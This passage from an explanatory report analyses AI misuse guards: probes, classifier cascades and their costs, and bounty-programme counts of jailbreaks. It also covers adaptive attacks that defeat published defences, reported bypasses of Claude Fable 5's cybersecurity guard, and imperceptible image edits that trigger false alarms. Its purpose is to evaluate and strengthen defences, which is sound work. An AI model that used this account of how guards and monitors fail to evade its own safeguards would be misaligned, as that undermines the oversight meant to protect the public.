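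The simplest probe works like the spam filter from the start of the report. If h_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe computes

z_t = w · h_t + b

and turns the result into a probability with

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A z_t of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher values mean harm is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one list, and the probe did worse when they used fewer layers.

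A probe can need far less computation than a separate classifier. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The 2025 study tested probes on prompts alone. A probe that averaged its evidence over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier tested, because a dangerous passage can be a tiny part of a long prompt. A probe that used a moving average did about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer worked better, matching a text classifier that used about a quarter as much computation as that model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that the retrained layer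 would add about 4% to the guarded model's computation, and the moving-average probe about 0.1%.

For the 2026 probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one harmless word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it each score −2, the average is −1.4, so the guard would let the answer continue. Without averaging, that word would be classified as almost certainly harmful. A passage in which most tokens score high still has a high average. In use, the system uses a moving average instead, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so it has to store only one number.

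### Why a harmless opening shouldn't count against the answer

A probe that scores unfinished text has another problem, which comes from labelling the exchange as a whole. Imagine two training examples with the same harmless opening. One turns harmful later and the other doesn't, so their labels are 1 and 0. If training counts every token equally, the average penalty for a probability p on the shared opening is

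−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½. This would be a reasonable forecast of how the exchange will end. But the guard has to decide whether to stop the text it has now, and nothing in the opening justifies stopping it.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the tokens unequal weights:

L = Σ ω_t × ℓ(y, p̄_t), with ω_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_u / τ)

Here p̄_t is the probability corresponding to the averaged score z̄_t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the scored positions u in the exchange. Tokens with higher scores get more weight, and the temperature τ controls how much more. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, while a very large τ weights all tokens almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

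With that setting, a token that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. In an exchange that turns harmful, the probe can score the opening at −3 with almost no effect on the loss, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. The same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If a harmless exchange has 99 scored positions at −3 and one at 3, the high-scoring position gets about 80% of the weight, so training strongly lowers its score. This suits a guard that stops an answer after a single high score.

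The probe let through the most attacks when the researchers used neither the averaging nor the weighted penalty. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best.

### Two classifiers that make different mistakes

On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did better than the smaller text classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The best results came from averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier before converting them to probabilities.

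Averaging helps most when two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose that the errors in both scores have variance v and correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

v × (1 + r) / 2

If two classifiers' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes only 5% of the error variance, but if the correlation is 0.5, it removes 25%. Cunningham and colleagues compared how two text classifiers and a probe ranked the same attacks. They found that the two text classifiers agreed more with each other than the probe did with the larger of them. Combining the two text classifiers improved results only modestly, although it took more compute than adding a probe.

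They chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which can make a combination look better than it is. This probably matters little here, because equal weights were nearly the best for combining the probe with the larger text classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. A lower correlation between the two classifiers shows that they tend to misjudge different exchanges, so one can make up for some of the other's mistakes, but it doesn't show that probes are harder to fool.

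### The January 2026 production system

The finished guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines all these parts. A probe reads every exchange as the model generates its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the guard bases its decision on

0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In the background test that Cunningham and colleagues ran in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. The probe uses almost no computation, so nearly all the computation goes to the second stage's processing of that 5.5%. As a result, the system uses about one-eighth as much computation as the cascade with two text classifiers.

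| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The guard therefore needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the separate classifiers needed. If those classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper, the new guard would increase it by about 0.8%. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

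The production guard refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the newer version of the separate classifiers in the same paper's table. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, but it measures from the original 0.38%, which is the rise that wasn't statistically significant. The production guard refused about 1,400 more queries in every ten million than the cascade without a probe. The probe's extra flags on scientific requests may be one reason.

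### Gemini's probes and unfamiliar inputs

In the same month, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. The probes read only the prompt. The researchers trained nearly all of them on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on kinds of input missing from the training data, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

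Most of the older designs failed on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones, as the 2025 Anthropic study had explained. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average rises only from −1 to −0.999. Attention probes give each token a learned weight instead of treating all tokens alike, but enough unimportant tokens can still outweigh the important ones.

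Taking the single highest score solves this and creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest average:

score = max over t of (Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

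The number v_j is the score of token j and a_j is its learned weight. The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers simply prompted to classify the text:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
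| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The selected probe got most of the benefit without training on long prompts. On other unfamiliar inputs, it still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two-fifths of those disguised by another model. A better way of averaging tokens can help a probe find a harmful passage in a long text, but only if the probe can recognise the passage as harmful.

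Kramár and colleagues rank classifiers by a single weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. These scores can be low even though the miss rates in the table are high, because false alarms on ordinary traffic dominate the total. They say at one point that another of their probes outperformed all the language models, but their main results give that probe 2.50%, worse than Flash.

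Their cascade, like the malware system that Ponte and colleagues built, uses two thresholds and sends only the prompts that score between them to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower error than either classifier alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was large enough that many of these differences could be due to chance.

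Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### Finding the harmful part of a long session

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the results. A guard that labels a whole session as harmful doesn't identify which request or action to stop. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for this problem at Reflection AI to guard the company's model, Beam (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

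The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, tiny next to a model with 501 billion. It compresses each token's activations into 64 numbers, then updates a running summary of the session, so its score can depend on much earlier tokens. The work per token stays the same however long the session gets.

Alfano and colleagues divided their training sessions into segments, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model then worked through a series of policy questions about each segment and labelled it harmful or harmless. The researchers trained the probe on more than a million of these labels and compared it with several text monitors, which are language models that read the same segments. One of them was the open model Kimi K3. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless sessions, then measured the results on new data:

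| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe did much better than Kimi K3 on segments but barely better on sessions. Kimi K3 usually detected that a session contained harm, but it missed many of the individual harmful segments. The probe also flagged more harmless segments, though mostly in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged only 0.8% of the segments in completely harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of its apparent false alarms in harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that had not been labeled.

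The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test used, whereas Kimi K3 was a general model following a written policy. The test also left out segments that the labelling model couldn't decide on, which were probably among the hardest. The two rates in the last row aren't strictly comparable because Kimi K3 judged each coding session as a whole, while the probe scored every token.

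Alfano and colleagues trained matching probes with either one label per segment or one per session, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained with segment labels was much better at finding harmful requests (0.90 against 0.64) and slightly worse at recognising harmful sessions (0.95 against 0.96).

At the 5% setting, the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful segment in 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, and it raised no alarm in another 168. A guard that stops a session at the first alarm would therefore often act too late to prevent the first harmful step. Detecting harmful segments is harder under a stricter limit on false alarms. When the limit on falsely flagged sessions was 1% instead of 5%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful segments and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

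With 64 users at once, the probe also slowed Beam's output by 4.8% when the two shared a processor, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the slowdown to 0.6%, but the operator then had to pay for five processors instead of four.

### OpenAI's filter and open guard models

The probes that the large companies have described differ mainly in how they combine tokens and in what their training labels cover. Alfano and colleagues compare them, including one that OpenAI described in November 2026:

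| Company | What the probe does with each token | How it combines tokens | What one label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | A turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Highest average in a short stretch | A whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Learned weights with decay | A turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running summary | A segment |

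OpenAI has also used a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2025 documents, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a risky subject such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute checks whether the content is harmful. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get past the safeguards. Recognising a subject is easier, but a topic filter escalates every ordinary biology question, so the system's compute use depends on how many people ask about biology.

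OpenAI says less about how its newest guards work. In September 2026, it wrote that the hacking abilities of its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, which requires strong safeguards against malicious users. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a combination of training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Operators who can't build their own guard can download one. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model trained to classify requests and answers according to a safety policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind, which takes a policy as input and reasons about whether a text breaks it. The operator can therefore change the rules without retraining the model, whereas a Constitutional Classifier needs new training data when its rules change.

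OpenAI tested two sizes of this model using F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged texts that really are forbidden, P, with the share of forbidden texts that the model flags, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Both sizes scored 82.9% on a moderation test that OpenAI published in 2022, slightly above the 79.8% that GPT-5 scored in its reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, a collection of toxic and harmless chat messages, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5's 81.0%. These are F1 scores, which depend on how common forbidden texts are in the test, so they don't show how many false alarms the model would raise on traffic where harm is rare. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every text can take a lot of time and computation.

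## How have these guards fared in tests and in use?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on fixed collections of texts, and most designers test their guards the same way. A fixed test is easy to repeat, and every guard is tested on the same texts. But it measures what share of a particular set of attacks a guard misses, while an attacker needs only one input that works and can keep looking for it.

Suppose that a guard catches 99% of the attacks in a collection. If an attacker's attempts were independent of each other and no better than those in the collection, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through would be

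1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps trying variations on a bad idea will do worse than this, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. An adaptive test measures the second case, because the testers know the defence and adjust their attacks to it.

### Public prompts and unseen prompts

Many fixed collections have also been online for years, so a guard's training data may contain the same prompts later used to test it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this in ten downloadable guard models from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall,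 classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Young suspects that the guards had trained on the public prompts. But the two sets also had different shares of harmless prompts: roughly four in ten of the public ones, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would therefore score about 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even if it had never seen any of them before.

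This can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. To score 91.0% on the public prompts, the guard must have caught at least 84% of the harmful ones, even if it never flagged a harmless one. It can't have caught more than 36% of the harmful new prompts. But the new prompts were of different kinds and may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the guard had memorised the public ones.

Young argues that designers should judge guards mainly by how well they handle unseen prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between its accuracy on public prompts and on new ones, at 6.5 percentage points. But a guard can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. No guard classified more than about half of the new prompts correctly, so Granite-Guardian can't have scored much above 56% on the public ones. It was also one of two guards that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying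 it.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading. The Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones, so their overall accuracy would have been high on a test made up mostly of harmless prompts.

### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the 12 were classifiers that scan what a model reads for instructions planted by an outsider. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these classifiers and 71% against the fourth.

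The designers' low figures may have been accurate for the attacks they tried, but it was a mistake to treat them as forecasts of what would happen once attackers knew about the defence. Blacklight, the query-monitoring defence described earlier, had likewise stopped every standard search its designers tried, but most searches that Feng and colleagues adapted to it succeeded. The 71% isn't a safe forecast either. An adaptive test shows only that attackers can do at least this well, and a better attack might raise the figure.

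Anthropic's 2025 tests used human attackers. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, defined here as a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But this version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so some of its strength came from blocking harmless requests.

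Anthropic first tested the improved version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the guard and 4.4% of the time with it. In February 2025, it opened a demonstration with eight levels to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The earlier 4.4% was an average over thousands of separate prompts, so no one could tell from it whether such a jailbreak existed.

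### Counting serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounty programmes for the four guards in their 2026 paper, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to get each guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it makes the guarded model answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

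| Guard | Guarded model | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

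The rates suggest that the production guard is almost four times as strong as the oldest one, but they come from very few discoveries. The intervals in the last column show how much chance alone could have changed them. They assume that every query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability. If the true rate for the production guard is λ per thousand queries, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is

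e^(−198λ) × (1 + 198λ)

The chance of finding at most one vulnerability falls to 2.5% when the true rate, λ, is 0.028, the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, 0.0001, the chance of finding at least one is about 2.5%. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a small fraction of the measured rate to more than five times that rate. The interval overlaps the oldest guard's.

A direct comparison gives a similar result. If the oldest guard and the production guard were equally strong, there would be about a 15% chance of the production guard having at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. The evidence that the three newer guards as a group beat the oldest is stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

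These calculations account for chance but not for differences between the tests. The guarded models varied, but Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much because their earlier work found that the result depends largely on the strength of the classifiers. For the last two guards, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the rates may understate the strength of the newer guards. But the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged participants from pursuing or submitting some attacks that would have counted as serious.

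Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an attacker who sends thousands of nearly identical ones lowers the rate without testing the guard any harder. Hours would be a useful check, but participants reported their own discovery times. The one serious vulnerability in the production guard took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Someone found a serious vulnerability in each of the other guards in less time.

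An attacker who wants to build a weapon gains more from answers to all eight questions than from answers to most of them. Attackers got all eight answers in four attacks on the oldest guard, after an average of 27 hours' work, and in one attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight past the cascade or the production guard.

In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had missed these weaknesses in 569,000 queries. The production guard was tested with about a third as many queries, and the paper gives no corresponding expert result for it. No universal jailbreak was found for that guard, but none would have been found for the cascade either without the expert testers.

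Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through. A classifier can't stop an answer if the system fails to send it the text or act on its decision. Testing the classifier alone would miss these failures, so the researchers recommend testing the complete system that people will use.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

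Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The reason for such a margin is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage when

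p × H > (1 − p) × B

or equivalently when p is greater than B / (B + H). If H is 10,000 times B, the guard should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests close to that threshold are harmless. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter followed the same logic with the opposite priorities, since losing a legitimate email was worse than receiving spam.

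A fallback reduces B because the user still gets an answer, which justifies an even lower threshold. It also changes what H should include, because blocking Fable prevents little damage if the weaker model or an ordinary search engine could give the same help.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. The earlier guard on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, so it would have interrupted 5% of sessions only if a typical session contained about 100 queries. The comparison shows how much more often a broad guard can affect ordinary users, but it doesn't show that Fable's classifiers were less accurate, because they covered far more subjects.

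One of the safeguards, which restricted help with developing advanced language models, initially gave users no notice. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. A mistaken restriction does more harm when it is hidden, because the user may take a deliberately limited answer for the best the model can do.

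According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got past the cybersecurity guard for single questions about software vulnerabilities. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, but it did not complete a long malicious task. The institute warned that its testing period had been short and its methods new to this setting, so these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

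### One bypass and its consequences

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's guard. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

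Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to compare with other models, because the bypass added little danger if anyone could already get the same result elsewhere.

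The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from a fixed test of one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected programmers who mostly had nothing to do with the problem.

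The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted a scale with five levels, from informational to critical. A jailbreak is scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational whatever the other scores are.

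Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary security scanners already detect the flaw. The 2026 paper's count of serious vulnerabilities, however, is based on comparing answers with those of an unguarded model, so it measures whether the guard failed but not how much an attacker gained.

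### Loosening the biology guard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. The decision benefited people who had no biology questions, but students, patients and doctors who did have them got answers from a weaker model.

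The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could then ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but the classifier would have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic describes its update as mainly an improvement in telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which needn't cause more misses. It says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. It didn't publish the share of harmful requests that either version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced safety.

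The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, including those Anthropic intended, so it also isn't a fall in the false positive rate. Fable still falls back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers useful for both medicine and weapons. Someone developing a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. A classifier can accurately identify the subject of a question about this work without being able to determine the person's intent.

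For such cases, Anthropic plans to rely more on who is asking, and it offers vetted researchers access with looser safeguards. The decision then depends less on the classifier, although vetting can also lead to mistakes.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at hacking, so a missed attack was more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 1, reports that the company therefore kept a wide safety margin. Anthropic expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch but more than with Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

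Part of this improvement came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where the search more often helps attackers. The classifier also blocked defensive coding work less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users.

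These blocks had been costing Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. False alarms in this field can also reduce safety, because a programmer whose request to repair a known flaw is blocked may leave the flaw in place for longer.

Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's own coverage test. A fixed test can't measure further improvement once a guard gets a perfect score, so Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times and see when the guard blocked it. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

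Three outside groups tested it too:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan (question test) | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on 2 dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

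These results are good, but they have limits. Four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended in a working exploit, though Fable 5.1 hadn't supplied all of it. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. Gray Swan's result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% on similar questions. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak doesn't exclude less severe ones, because "critical" is the highest of its five levels.

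The guard's breadth disadvantages legitimate security professionals. It triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 then took over, so Fable 5.1 was almost exactly as capable as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Anthropic wanted this for attackers, but legitimate security testers without special access get no benefit from the newer model either.

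Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations with a beneficial use can apply for Mythos 5.2. In its help page for all three Fable versions, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine security work. It also advises against using the models for professional biology or drug development.

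According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. If the user switches back to Fable in the same conversation, the original request may trigger the classifiers again.

Anthropic also charges for certain requests that it refuses before the model has produced any output, including those that its biology classifier blocks. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and has limited the charge to categories where false positives are rarest. In Debenedetti and colleagues' terms, the charge makes a flagged query more expensive, but people whose queries the guard flags by mistake also pay it.

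### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker may want a guard to block harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on guards that judge an image together with a written request. The researchers altered harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pet photos, in ways that people would not notice. Four leading guards then rejected them in 78% to 84% of tests, even though the researchers didn't know in advance what request would accompany each picture.

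Shi and colleagues imagine a competitor or vandal who posts such pictures online. Someone downloads one, uploads it to an image editor and gets a notice that they submitted violent or sexual material. The picture looks normal to them, and they cannot find out why the guard rejected it. If the service suspends accounts after several flags, as many platforms do, an innocent user could lose their account because of someone else's attack.

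The attackers in this study had full access to the guards' weights. This is realistic for guards that anyone can download, but the success rates don't apply to a company's private guard. The study didn't test guards that read only text, and it doesn't show that anyone has carried out such attacks outside a laboratory.

Making a guard quicker to block reduces the number of harmful inputs that evade it, but may also make false alarms easier to provoke. Shi and colleagues warn that if false alarms become common enough, frustrated users may turn the guard off where they can.

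## Can a classifier be proved safe from evasion?

Tests can show that an attack works, but they can't show that no attack does. A certificate can do this within limits. It is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's decision. If f(x) is the decision on an input x, and N(x) is the set of changed versions that the proof covers, the guarantee is that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x)

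A certificate proves that a classifier's decision on an input will stay the same if the input is changed by no more than a set amount. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and has unlimited computing power, so it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. The decision can still be wrong. If a detector misses a malicious file, a certificate for that file proves that the detector will also miss slightly altered versions of it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier judges correctly and that also have a certificate for changes up to a given size.

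### Voting over altered copies

Checking every changed version of an input separately is impractical. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *RS-Del* that doing so for every edit of up to 128 bytes to a program file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. They needed only thousands because they used randomised smoothing, in which the classifier judges many randomly altered copies of the input and the majority decides. To make each copy, they delete each element of the input, such as a byte or a word, with probability p.

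Suppose that p is 0.9 and that the classifier judges 95% of the copies of a message to be spam. An attacker then replaces r words. In some copies, the random deletions remove all the replaced words, and these copies are the same as ones made from the original message. This happens with probability 0.9ʳ, so the attacker can affect at most the remaining share of the copies, 1 − 0.9ʳ. The share judged to be spam is therefore at least

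0.95 − (1 − 0.9ʳ)

For five replacements the bound is 0.54, so the message stays blocked whichever words the attacker chose. For six it is 0.48, which is too low to prove that the message stays blocked, although the attack may still fail. Huang and colleagues proved that the same bound holds when the attacker inserts or deletes words. In practice, the 95% is estimated from a sample of copies, so the calculation uses a cautious lower figure, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

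At a deletion rate of 0.9, the method could certify at most six changes, even if every copy were judged to be spam. Certifying more changes requires deleting more of the input, which leaves the classifier with less information. The table shows this trade-off for MalConv, the malware detector that reads raw bytes, on one of the study's two collections of Windows files. The last column follows from the formula.

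| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified change | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary detector) | 98.9% | None | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The detector still works surprisingly well when given only half a percent of a file. Its certificates are already almost as large as the method allows, so a better detector would hardly enlarge them.

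At the 99.5% setting, certified accuracy was 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. That covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ versions of a 10-kilobyte file, but the median certificate of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file's size. Small edits matter in practice. When Huang and colleagues ran industry detection rules on a sample of files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. But four of the six published attacks they tried on their own detector made changes far larger than it could certify. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes the same criticism, that many attackers can make bigger edits.

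A defender can enlarge the certificates for malicious files by giving up certificates for harmless ones, which matter less because few attackers want a detector to flag a harmless file. Huang and colleagues did this by shifting the voting threshold in favor of the malicious class. The median certificate for malicious files rose to as much as 582 bytes, with the same accuracy.

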